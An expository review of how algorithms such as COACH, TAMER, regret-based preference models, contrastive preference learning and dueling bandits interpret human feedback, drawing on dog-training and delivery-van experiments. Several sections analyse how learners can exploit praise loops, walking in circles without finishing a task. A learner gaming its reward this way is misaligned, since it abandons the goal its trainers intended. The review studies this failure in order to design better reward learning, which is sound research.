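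MacGlashan and colleagues tested this version on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. It learned five behaviours involving a ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that required combining earlier lessons. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately reduced the praise over time, so the test shows that COACH can use such feedback but doesn't establish whether ordinary users provide it.

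In one case, TAMER also reliably forgot what it had learned. The researchers gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still near the ball, and then rewarded it for moving forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. A single, smaller reward for doing so made it start moving, because the reward lowered TAMER's estimate of how good staying still was.

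The same thing can happen in the three-action task. Suppose the trainer gives the best action +2.6 once and then, as the learner improves, 0 nine times. TAMER's estimate for the best action is the average, 0.26. If the only feedback on the middling action is an early +0.6, TAMER will switch to that action.

### The experiment with three kinds of dog

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether feedback depends on the learner's policy by asking people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing green cells. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

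For two episodes, the dog's behavior matched its label. In the third, every dog took the detour, so all participants judged the same first step. They responded on a slider from punishment (−50) to reward (+50), with "do nothing" at zero.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation | Sign of the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 | Positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Zero |
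| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Negative |

People gave significantly more positive feedback to the dog that had performed badly before than to either of the others. A fixed judgement of the step cannot explain this difference, so the experiment is good evidence against TAMER's assumption. The preprint does not give the number of participants, which makes it harder to judge how precise the averages are.

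The results do not fit the advantage well either. A dog that has always taken the detour and takes it again is doing no better or worse than usual, so its advantage is zero. Yet this dog received the harshest feedback, although the difference from the good dog was not significant. Participants may have made a fixed judgement by comparing the detour with the shortest route, or they may have lost patience with a dog that repeated a mistake they had already criticised. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that earlier behaviour affects whether people praise or criticise an action, which is weaker than the claim COACH needs.

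### Convergence with other kinds of feedback

If trainers do not reliably give advantages, an algorithm should also cope with other feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) studies three kinds of feedback: the reward for the latest step, the advantage, and "policy feedback", which is 1 if the agent takes the action the trainer wants and 0 otherwise.

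They find that the original COACH can learn the wrong behaviour from rewards because it ignores the discount rate, γ. In their example, going right earns 10 at once, while going left earns 4 and then 10. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. With γ = 0.5, going left is worth 9, but COACH treats it as worth 14 and goes left. They expect the same problem with policy feedback, but not with advantages.

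Their variant, E-COACH (episodic COACH), keeps a trace *e* of all the actions in the current episode and reduces the weight of later feedback. At step *t* it computes

$$e \leftarrow e + \frac{\nabla_{\theta}\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\gamma^{t} f\, e$$

Each piece of feedback thus gives credit to every earlier action in the episode. This is appropriate for rewards because an action should get credit for the rewards it leads to. It also works for advantages, without counting later consequences twice on average, even though each advantage already includes them. The proof depends on the constraint that advantages average to zero under the current policy, so the feedback on later actions cancels out on average and each action keeps credit only for its own advantage.

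Shah and colleagues prove convergence for all three kinds of feedback, though with reward or advantage feedback the learner may reach only a local optimum or a saddle point. The proof for policy feedback also has a gap, because it assumes that a learner who always acts correctly receives 1 at every step forever, but many tasks end when the learner reaches a goal.

Suppose the goal is two correct steps away, each correct step earns 1, a step back earns 0, and γ is 0.9. Going straight to the goal earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Repeating the first step and the step back forever earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.3, so the learner gets the most praise by never finishing. If the step back earned −1 instead, the loop would earn only about 0.5, and finishing would be better.

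In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, E-COACH earned high rewards with all three kinds of feedback, so the problem does not always arise. TAMER did badly with one-step rewards, which leave out future rewards, and had some difficulty with advantages. A program supplied all the feedback, so whether the problem matters in practice depends on how human trainers behave.

### Praise that a learner can exploit

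A series of dog-training experiments shows that people readily create such loops. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) reported the first two experiments. A longer article, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), reanalyses them and adds several more.

The task uses a three-by-three grid. A dog starts in the bottom left corner and has to follow the left and top edges to a house in the top right corner. The other four cells are a garden it must avoid. In the first experiment, 39 people each watched 24 different dogs take one step and responded to every step on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to treats (+1). Together, the steps covered every possible move.

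They then added up the feedback for a dog that follows the path for three steps, cuts down through the garden and returns to its starting point. The average total was +1.20 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.61), so a dog that wanted only praise and treats could walk in circles and never enter the house. The researchers calculated the best policy for such a dog with γ = 0.99, and under the feedback of 38 of the 39 participants, that policy was to walk in circles.

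Participants seemed to think that dogs take later rewards into account. When asked whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing, 35 of the 39 said it would. People also created loops when they could not mix words with physical feedback. In a follow-up, 36 of 40 people created at least one loop when they could use only shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and 35 of 40 did so when they could use only scolding and praise.

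These loops are evidence against the advantage interpretation too. On a grid where every move has a certain outcome, and with no discounting, the advantage of a step is

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = r + V^{\pi}(s') - V^{\pi}(s)$$

The values cancel along any route that returns to its starting point, so the advantages along it add up to the task's rewards. This loop crosses the garden without reaching the house, so its total should be negative whatever policy the dog follows. The calculation requires all the steps to come from the same policy, but participants in this experiment judged a different dog each time.

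In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog improved on a fixed schedule, performed perfectly on days six and seven, and walked around the loop on day eight. By then it had an optimal policy as far as participants could tell, so no step should have earned praise. Participants still gave the loop an average total of +0.67, and 24 of the 37 gave a positive total.

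### How quickly praise fades

Praise weakened as the dog improved, as the advantage interpretation predicts. To see whether it would eventually reach zero, the researchers repeated the experiment with 41 people and seven perfect days in a row. When the dog walked around the loop the next day, the average total was +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. But praise for the correct steps along the path was still about 0.43, close to the 0.5 that meant "Good dog!" on the scale.

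Praise fell by about 0.05 per day over this experiment. At that rate, it would have taken roughly nine more perfect days to reach zero. People's ratings of the dog's ability followed its true ability closely while it was learning, with an average correlation of 0.93, so they seem to have known that the dog had improved and kept praising it anyway.

The 2019 article concludes that people use rewards and punishments mainly to communicate. On this account, a biscuit tells the dog that its step was correct, and the trainer expects the dog to work out what behaviour the trainer wants. A learner of this kind considers every possible target policy and judges how well each one explains the feedback so far:

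$$P(\pi^{\star} \mid \text{history}) \;\propto\; P(\pi^{\star}) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^{\star})$$

Here $f_i$ is the feedback for action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. Such a learner has no incentive to repeat a loop of actions for praise, because it treats praise as evidence about the goal and not as something valuable in itself. Similarly, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) report in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expected harmless punishments with a clear message to work as well as harmful ones.

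The simplest version of this account, in which trainers praise correct actions and punish incorrect ones, does not explain some results. It does not predict that praise will fade. It also does not predict that people will praise a dog that used to walk through the green cells for taking the detour, since the detour was never the correct route. In the first experiment with the garden, a group of 16 participants also praised any step along the path, including steps away from the house. Most of them had mentioned going to the house when they described the task, so they had probably not misunderstood it. They may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go.

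### No single model fits all trainers

None of these interpretations explains all the results. Treating feedback as a reward fails because people's feedback creates reward loops, treating it as a fixed judgement fails because the learner's earlier behaviour affects it, and treating it as the advantage fails because people keep praising actions the learner has mastered. It might be better to model feedback as partly a fixed judgement of the action and partly its advantage. Praise for a correct action would then shrink as the learner improves but stay above zero, and a trainer could praise a detour by the bad dog but criticise the same detour by the alright dog. The share of each part would have to be estimated from data and could differ from person to person.

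The 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues describes evidence of other differences between trainers. Some mostly rewarded correct actions and ignored mistakes, while others mostly punished mistakes and ignored correct actions. Experience with training pets affected which strategy people used. In a separate study the survey covers, researchers changed what trainers meant by silence by telling them how the learner would interpret it.

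Silence is a particular problem for COACH, which treats it as zero feedback and leaves the policy unchanged. If feedback is the advantage, silence after an expert's action means that the action was right, but silence from a trainer who only gives rewards means that it was wrong. To handle this ambiguity, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) developed algorithms that interpret feedback, including its absence, in light of the trainer's strategy.

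An algorithm can learn successfully from feedback that it misinterprets. Zhang and colleagues report that a version of TAMER with deep neural networks outperformed its own human trainers, even though it assumes fixed judgements, which conflicts with the dog experiments. To choose the best action, the learner only needs feedback that ranks that action first. Recovering a reward function is harder because the algorithm must also determine whether the trainer gave a smaller biscuit because the action was worse or because the dog was better trained. Observing the trainer on a task with a known goal could help distinguish these cases, much as Ghosal and colleagues used known rewards to estimate how reliably a person chooses.

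## Comparisons of behaviour read as regret

A person can watch two short clips of a robot or a vehicle and pick the better one, instead of rating single actions. Most algorithms that learn from such choices assume that people tend to pick the clip that collects more reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of optimal behaviour. COACH also interprets feedback as an advantage, but relative to the learner's current policy. Knox and colleagues' model compares behaviour with the best possible policy, so it assumes that people know what Bellman-optimal behaviour would achieve.

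### Two scores for one segment

A segment is a short run of states and actions, often only a few steps long. Its partial return *G* is the sum of the rewards along it. The partial return model is the Bradley-Terry model from the first section with β = 1:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \text{logistic}(G_1 - G_2)$$

The regret model keeps the logistic function but changes the score. In a task without discounting or random outcomes, the regret of a segment that goes from $s_{\text{first}}$ to $s_{\text{last}}$ is

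$$\text{regret} = V^{\star}(s_{\text{first}}) - \big[G + V^{\star}(s_{\text{last}})\big], \qquad P(1 \succ 2) = \text{logistic}(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1)$$

The term in square brackets is the highest total reward still achievable after starting with this segment. By Bellman optimality, it can't exceed the value of the first state, so regret is zero for an optimal segment and positive for any other.

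Suppose that two segments start in states with a value of 10.

| | Segment 1 | Segment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward collected | −2 | −1 |
| Value of the last state | 12 | 9 |
| Regret | 10 − (−2 + 12) = 0 | 10 − (−1 + 9) = 2 |

Segment 1 collects less reward, so under the partial return model the person has only a 27% chance of choosing it. Under the regret model the chance is 88%, because segment 1 is optimal and segment 2 has a regret of 2.

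Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car near a brick wall. In one clip, the car speeds towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet, so it has lost no reward. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape and loses a little reward. Partial return favours the first clip and regret favours the second. The two models can disagree like this when clips show unfinished behaviour, but they agree when both clips start in the same state and continue until the task ends, because there is no future left to value.

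When actions have random outcomes, regret becomes the sum of $V^{\star}(s) - Q^{\star}(s,a)$ over the steps, where each term is the negative of the optimal advantage. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying 500. Buying it loses 0.5 on average, so its regret is 0.5 whether or not it wins. A winning ticket has a partial return of 499, and the simpler formula above would also favour it, because that formula does not separate the quality of the decision from luck.

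### What perfect data would reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that, if people follow the regret model, an algorithm given every possible comparison, each repeated infinitely often, could find a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Optimal segments have zero regret, the lowest possible, so they are the segments that no other segment beats more than half the time, and the actions in them are the optimal actions.

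This guarantee covers behaviour in the same environment, but not the reward itself. On the map from the first section, with costs of 2, 3 and 6, the three roads have regrets of 0, 0 and 1. Costs of 0, 5 and 6 give the same regrets, so no comparison under the regret model can distinguish the two sets of costs. The partial return model could, because it compares the costs directly.

Under partial return, we also can't infer a constant added to the reward for every step from choices between segments of equal length, because it doesn't change the difference between their returns. The constant can still change the best policy. If each step towards a goal has a reward of −1, adding 2 makes every reward 1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. If segments have only one step, choices contain no information about the discount rate either.

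A further problem arises when people never make mistakes. In one of Knox and colleagues' examples, a safe action earns 0 and a risky one either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal probability. The risk is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. Under the partial return model, a person who never errs prefers winning to safety and safety to losing, so the choices are the same in both cases. Occasional errors could distinguish the cases in principle. Under the logistic formula, a person would choose safety over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is 11 and once in 8,000 if it is 9, but few studies could measure that difference.

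### The delivery experiment

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants on Mechanical Turk and taught them to direct a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each step cost 1 dollar on ordinary road and 2 on brick road, a coin added 1, and a roadblock took away 1. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

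They measured each model's cross-entropy loss on choices not used for fitting. A lower loss means the model gave a higher probability to what people chose. The last column converts each loss into a typical probability (the geometric mean).

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret predicts the answers better but leaves much of people's behaviour unexplained. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable because participants could also answer that two segments were equally good, and no model can score better than chance on those answers.

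A second analysis shows more directly that people consider the future. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants tended to prefer the segment that led to a greater improvement in state value (rank correlations of at least 0.3). This is evidence that partial return doesn't fully explain their preferences. But a rough sense of whether the van was getting closer to its destination could produce a similar correlation, so the result doesn't show that people calculate the optimal value.

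The researchers also used the choices to learn reward functions and tested the resulting policies. With about 18 to 91 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often. With about 181 or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, although the regret model's policies usually earned slightly more reward.

The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons, in which one segment ended the task early, solely to improve the partial return model's results in this test. Comparing segments of different lengths can reveal a constant added to the reward at every step. Without the second batch, the partial return model produced policies worse than moving at random.

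The regret model also had favourable conditions. Participants learned the rewards before making any choices, and the algorithm only had to find the weights of six known features. Knox and colleagues did make the best route hard to see from most positions, so the test did not depend on people always recognising optimal behaviour. But a single grid with three-step segments provides little evidence about tasks in which people must judge consequences much further ahead.

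### When an algorithm mistakes the advantage for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox et al., 2023) examines why algorithms that assume partial return often work well even if people's choices follow regret. Both models add up a number for each step, which is the reward under partial return and the optimal advantage under regret, and put the difference between the totals into the same logistic function. An algorithm that assumes partial return but receives choices based on regret therefore learns the optimal advantage and treats it as the reward.

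The error is often harmless in the environment where the person made the choices. An optimal action has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative advantage, so maximising total advantage still leads to optimal behaviour. The error can also make learning easier, because the learner only has to pick the best-scoring action at each step, without planning ahead. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) say in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that the main method for fine-tuning language models on human preferences can be derived from either model, and that the regret version avoids an arbitrary decision to ignore future rewards.

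Mistaking the advantage for a reward can still cause trouble in two situations. The first is when the algorithm adds an unwanted constant to every step. If each step of a task has a reward of −1, the optimal advantages along any closed loop average −1 per step, because the values cancel as they did in the dog-training loops. An estimate that is too high by more than 1 per step therefore makes walking in circles look better than finishing.

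In the other case, the environment changes. On the map, the roads from A to B and from B to C have advantages of 0, and the direct road from A to C has an advantage of −1. Suppose ice now sends the traveller back to A on half of all attempts to reach B, and a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one. Reaching B takes two attempts on average, so the route through B costs 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, and the direct road is better at 6. If the algorithm uses the old advantages as rewards, every attempt to reach B has a reward of 0, even when it fails, while the direct road has a reward of −1. The algorithm therefore keeps sending the traveller towards B.

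Assuming regret from the start doesn't necessarily prevent this. Costs of 0, 5 and 6 fit the original choices perfectly, but they also make the route through B appear to have a lower total cost on the icy map.

### Learning a policy without a reward function

A practical disadvantage of the regret model is that calculating regret requires the optimal values for the current reward estimate, which change whenever the estimate changes. Knox and colleagues approximate these values with a set of policies prepared in advance. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) avoids the calculation by learning the policy directly.

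They use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the best policy earns a high reward but also keeps some randomness. A number α controls how much randomness is worth. In this setting the optimal advantage and the optimal policy determine each other:

$$A^{\star}(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^{\star}(a \mid s)$$

If the best policy takes an action often, that action has an advantage close to zero, and rare actions have very negative advantages. Substituting this expression into the regret model gives a choice probability that depends only on the policy:

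$$P(1 \succ 2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\text{segment 1}} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi^{\star}(a_t \mid s_t) - \sum_{\text{segment 2}} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi^{\star}(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)$$

For example, let α and γ both be 1. If the policy takes the two actions in segment 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, and those in segment 2 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, the products are 0.4 and 0.1. The person should then choose segment 1 with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. Training adjusts the policy until these probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible. This is ordinary supervised learning, without a reward function or reinforcement learning.

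The method also removes the unwanted constant. The probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1, so an algorithm can't raise every advantage by the same amount. This requirement is a softened form of Bellman optimality. As α approaches zero, it becomes the usual condition that the best action has an advantage of zero. Hejna and colleagues prove that any policy their method learns is optimal for some reward function. They also prove that, given unlimited choices from a person who follows the regret model, the learned policy is optimal for that person's reward function.

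With limited data, many policies fit the choices equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has shown or judged. The method therefore needs an extra rule that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. On simulated robot manipulation tasks with camera images, it matched earlier methods based on reinforcement learning, ran 1.6 times as fast and needed a quarter as many parameters. With more comparisons per segment, it outperformed them on five of six tasks. These results show that the regret model can be convenient to use, but they do not show that people follow it.

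### Raters with mistaken beliefs

Regret depends on the optimal value in the real environment, but a person can only use what they believe that value to be. In the example with two segments, suppose the person thinks the last state of segment 1 is worth 8 instead of 12. The totals are then −2 + 8 = 6 and −1 + 9 = 8, and the chance of choosing segment 1 falls from 88% to 12%. An algorithm that assumes the person knows the true value has to change the reward to fit a choice of segment 2.

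*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. In one segment the robot takes a single step to the left edge, and in the other it takes two steps along the ordinary route. Someone who wrongly believes that the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, near the treasure, will prefer the single step. An algorithm that knows the true layout and assumes the choice reflects regret will infer that the person wants the robot to be at the left edge.

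Their alternative scores a segment by its bootstrapped return:

$$G + V(s_{\text{last}})$$

This expression looks like the square bracket in the formula for regret, but *V* is now the person's estimate of future reward, which may be wrong. The algorithm learns *V* and the reward together from the choices. In the grid example, the mistaken belief goes into *V*, and the algorithm can discard *V* afterwards and plan with the reward and the true layout. *V* doesn't have to satisfy the Bellman equation, so this model still assumes that people look ahead, but not that they do so optimally.

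The algorithm can't separate goals from beliefs using comparisons of one-step segments alone, because these don't show whether the person values reaching the left edge or expects something good to happen afterwards. Longer segments can help, because if the robot goes to the edge and comes back without finding treasure, a person who wanted it to visit the edge will still count the visit as a gain, but a person who only expected a shortcut will not.

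Marklund and Van Roy prove that if a reward and some *V* together fit all of a person's preferences between segments, the reward also represents the person's long-run goals. They assume that the person imagines the future in one consistent way. They also assume that a segment has no permanent effect on the imagined future, so the basic form of the proof excludes tasks that can end permanently in either success or disaster.

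An algorithm that assumes bootstrapped return doesn't have to be told how its raters choose. If they choose by partial return, it can set *V* to zero. Marklund and Van Roy show that it also recovers a suitable reward if raters choose by regret and both the raters and the algorithm have a correct model of the environment. Algorithms that assume partial return or regret, however, can fail when raters choose by bootstrapped return.

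### Beliefs about the learner

Even a rater who understands the environment perfectly may not expect the learner to behave optimally. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) consider a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from the cliff. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a rater who expects the car to make mistakes has good reason to prefer the longer one. Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace the optimal advantage in the regret model with the advantage under the policy the rater expects the learner to follow.

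If these beliefs affect choices, the best belief for a rater to hold isn't always that the learner is optimal. Dandekar and colleagues show that if the rater's mistaken belief is an error of δ in the value of one action in one state, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ), or 10δ when γ is 0.9. The proof assumes that the rater chooses without error and the learner obeys every choice. Mistakes about two actions in the same state can add up, since the rater may undervalue the better action and overvalue the worse one.

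In a simulated grid with cliffs, the researchers varied both how often the learner acted at random and how often the simulated rater expected it to. When the learner acted at random half the time, its average return was −7.4 with a rater who knew this and −8.5 with one who expected no random actions. Underestimating the learner's control lowered the return more. When the learner never acted at random, its return was 7.9 with a rater who knew this, but only 3.5 with one who expected random actions half the time. Accurate expectations did not always give the best result, however. When the learner acted at random 10% of the time, it did better with a rater who expected no random actions than with one who expected the correct rate.

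To test whether people's beliefs matter, the researchers showed participants videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first saw the car drive safely, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group.

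People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen safe driving (*p* = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that in a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to have given the more cautious answers than the less cautious ones. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no introductory video. The analysis included only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

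Dandekar and colleagues attribute the difference to participants' beliefs about the car's ability, and participants' written comments on the car support this. But watching a crash could also make people care more about safety, whatever they think of the car. In that case the video would have changed the reward people were using, and correcting their beliefs about the car would not undo the change.

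### Teaching people to follow a model

Researchers can also try to make people's answers fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of doing this, using the same delivery task. They displayed each segment's partial return or regret next to it, trained people to calculate one of these quantities, or changed the wording of the question. All participants had learned the rewards beforehand.

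The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage choices based on partial return, the researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes. To encourage choices based on regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making. The table compares each method with a control group. "Better rewards" means the learned reward functions led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those from the control group. The researchers judged this from graphs, without a statistical test.

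| Method | Target model | People (method/control) | Shift towards the target | Better rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Partial return | 39/42 | *p* < 0.01 | Yes |
| | Regret | 43/42 | *p* < 0.01 | Yes |
| Train people | Partial return | 10/10 | *p* < 0.01 | No, worse |
| | Regret | 10/10 | *p* < 0.01 | Yes |
| Train people, then switch to a new task | Partial return | 10/10 | *p* < 0.01 | Yes |
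| | Regret | 10/10 | None | Yes |
| Change the question | Partial return | 9/9 | *p* < 0.05 | Yes |
| | Regret | 9/9 | Not significant | Yes |

Displaying the quantities and training people both led to close agreement with the target model, although the researchers never told people to use the displayed numbers. Changing the question had only a small effect. In a further experiment, ten people per group compared routes through tunnels with random exits. Neither alternative question significantly shifted choices towards its target, and one, meant to draw attention to the reward a segment could be expected to lead to, significantly shifted them towards regret instead.

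These *p*-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. In the training experiment, the tests treated about 500 comparisons per group as independent observations, although each group had only ten people. The researchers also excluded and replaced 9 of 19 people in the control group and 9 of 19 in the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 in the regret group, so the final groups may have differed in ways other than their training.

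In the new task, participants directed a spaceship, and the rewards were different. Those trained on regret rated the difficulty of concentrating at 2.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.2 for those trained on partial return. They also rated their ability to calculate the quantity they were trained on lower, at 4.6 compared with 6.0. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that fatigue prevented the regret training from having an effect. They also note that the control group already followed regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

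### Whether training validates the model

After training, a good fit mainly shows that people can follow instructions. This is especially clear in the training experiment because the researchers also changed the final question. They asked one group which path had the highest score so far, and the other which had the highest possible final score. People can calculate the correct answer to either question from the rules, so someone who answers correctly is reporting a calculation and may not be expressing a preference.

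Untrained participants give better evidence of how people naturally choose. In the new task, regret fitted their choices better than partial return fitted the choices of people trained to use it. Trained participants also rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average rating was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return in the original task, and 6.6 and 4.8 in the new one. People seem to find regret the more sensible rule even when they struggle to apply it.

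Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express a reward without changing the reward itself, and they don't present their methods as a test of the model. Their experiments can't fully check whether the reward stays the same, because the researchers assigned the participants' rewards. If someone has their own view of how a car should drive, training them to calculate a score might also change what they consider good driving. One check would be whether a reward learned from a person's answers after training also predicts the choices they made before it.

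A closer fit between people's choices and a model also doesn't guarantee a better learned reward. Training people on partial return made their choices fit that model much better, but the rewards learned from those choices were worse. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the reward under partial return, which can get worse when people make fewer errors. In the new task, training people on regret improved the learned rewards but not the fit.

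Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting several sets of answers, since different questions can draw out different information. In their example, asking about outcomes reveals that winning a lottery is better than losing, and asking about decisions reveals that buying a ticket is a mistake. An algorithm could use both sets if each answer were labelled with the question asked.

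## Pairwise choices assumed to obey the stochastic triangle inequality

The models in the previous section give an exact formula for how often a person picks one clip over another. Some algorithms assume only that the choice probabilities satisfy certain constraints, such as the stochastic triangle inequality. Its main use is in dueling bandits, where a learner looks for the best of several options by repeatedly comparing two of them and getting noisy results.

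### Finding the best option from noisy duels

In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a numerical reward. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, replaces the reward with a comparison between two options. Its main example is a search engine with *K* built-in ranking methods, installed for a new customer. Users can't easily score a list of results, but the engine can mix the results of two methods into one list and see which method's results get more clicks.

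The options have a true order, and the better of any two wins with a fixed probability above one half. As in the first section, the preference gap ε(A, B) is P(A over B) minus one half. The regret of a duel is the sum of the best option's gaps over the two options shown. If the best option would win 60% of duels against one of them and 75% against the other, the regret is 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35. The learner's regret is the total over *T* duels, which differs from the regret of a segment. It stops growing only when the learner shows the best option against itself.

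Yue and colleagues assume two things about any three options where A is better than B and B is better than C. Strong stochastic transitivity sets a lower limit on the gap between the ends:

$$\varepsilon(A,C) \ge \max\big[\varepsilon(A,B),\ \varepsilon(B,C)\big]$$

The stochastic triangle inequality sets an upper limit:

$$\varepsilon(A,C) \le \varepsilon(A,B) + \varepsilon(B,C)$$

If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, both win rates are 20 percentage points above 50%. A must then beat C between 70% and 90% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model fixes this rate at about 84%.

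Together, the two conditions make the size of the preference gap a metric. The upper limit is the triangle inequality for the longest side, and the lower limit guarantees it for the other two. Unlike a similarity rating, a preference gap has a natural zero at a choice probability of one half, so one cannot add a constant to every gap to remove a violation. Choices can therefore refute this triangle inequality.

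### What each condition does in the proof

Yue and colleagues' algorithm, Interleaved Filter, starts with a random option as its candidate and compares it with each remaining option in turn. It discards an option once the candidate is clearly better. An option that clearly beats the candidate replaces it, and a new round begins. Telling which of two options is better takes roughly 1/ε² duels times a logarithmic factor, where ε is the gap between them. Ignoring that factor, a gap of 0.1 takes about 100 duels and a gap of 0.01 about 10,000.

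Strong transitivity limits the number of rounds. The options that could replace the candidate are mostly better than it, and under strong transitivity a much better option is at least as likely to replace it as a slightly better one. In the worst case, all the better options are equally likely to replace it, and its rank still improves quickly. With 1,000 options, the expected number of steps from the worst option to the best is about 8.5. Without strong transitivity, the candidate might move up one place at a time and need 999 steps.

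A refined version of the algorithm also uses strong transitivity to discard options early. When a new candidate replaces the old one, the algorithm drops every option that was behind the old candidate, even if the gap could be due to chance. This is safe because an option better than the new candidate would be at least as likely as the new candidate to beat the old one, so it is unlikely to have been behind.

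The triangle inequality limits the regret from each duel. Suppose the candidate B loses to the best option A by a gap of 0.01 and beats C by 0.01. Ignoring the logarithmic factor, the algorithm may need 10,000 duels between B and C. By the triangle inequality, A's gap over C is at most 0.02, so each duel adds at most 0.03 of regret (0.01 for B and 0.02 for C), and the total is at most 300. If A's gap over C were 0.4, which the inequality rules out, each duel would add 0.41 and the total would be 4,100.

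The inequality allows two poor options to be almost equal and much worse than the best. A knockout tournament could waste many duels deciding between them. Interleaved Filter avoids this by also comparing the candidate with the best option in the same round, so a poor candidate is soon replaced.

With both conditions, the refined algorithm's expected regret is at most proportional to

$$\frac{K \log T}{\varepsilon(\text{best},\ \text{second best})}$$

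Yue and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. They need the triangle inequality only because they count the regret from both options in a duel. If they counted only the regret from the better option, strong transitivity would be enough.

This matters for reward learning, where the number of questions is often the main expense. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) distinguishes regret from sample complexity, which counts every comparison equally however bad the options are. Poor search results annoy users, but a paid rater costs the same whether the two clips being compared are good or bad. In the example above, B and C duel about 10,000 times whether or not the triangle inequality holds.

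### Why the Bradley-Terry model satisfies both

In the Bradley-Terry model, the preference gap depends only on the difference *x* between two scores. Setting β to 1, we can write it as

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} - \frac{1}{2}$$

Let *x* be the score difference between A and B, and *y* the score difference between B and C. The score difference between A and C is then *x* + *y*. Since *g* is increasing, *g*(*x* + *y*) is at least as large as both *g*(*x*) and *g*(*y*), which is strong transitivity.

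The triangle inequality follows from the shape of the curve. If *p* is the choice probability, the slope of the logistic curve is *p*(1 − *p*). This is highest at *p* = 0.5 and falls as *p* rises, so *g* is concave for positive differences: each further unit of difference adds less than the one before. A concave curve lies on or above the straight line between any two of its points. Because *g*(0) = 0, comparing the curve with the line from 0 to *x* + *y* gives

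$$g(x) \ge \frac{x}{x+y}\,g(x+y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(y) \ge \frac{y}{x+y}\,g(x+y)$$

Adding these gives *g*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) ≥ *g*(*x* + *y*). For the logistic curve we can also calculate the third gap exactly:

$$\varepsilon(A,C) = \frac{\varepsilon(A,B)+\varepsilon(B,C)}{1+4\,\varepsilon(A,B)\,\varepsilon(B,C)}$$

With two gaps of 0.2 this is 0.4/1.16, or about 0.34, which matches the 84% above.

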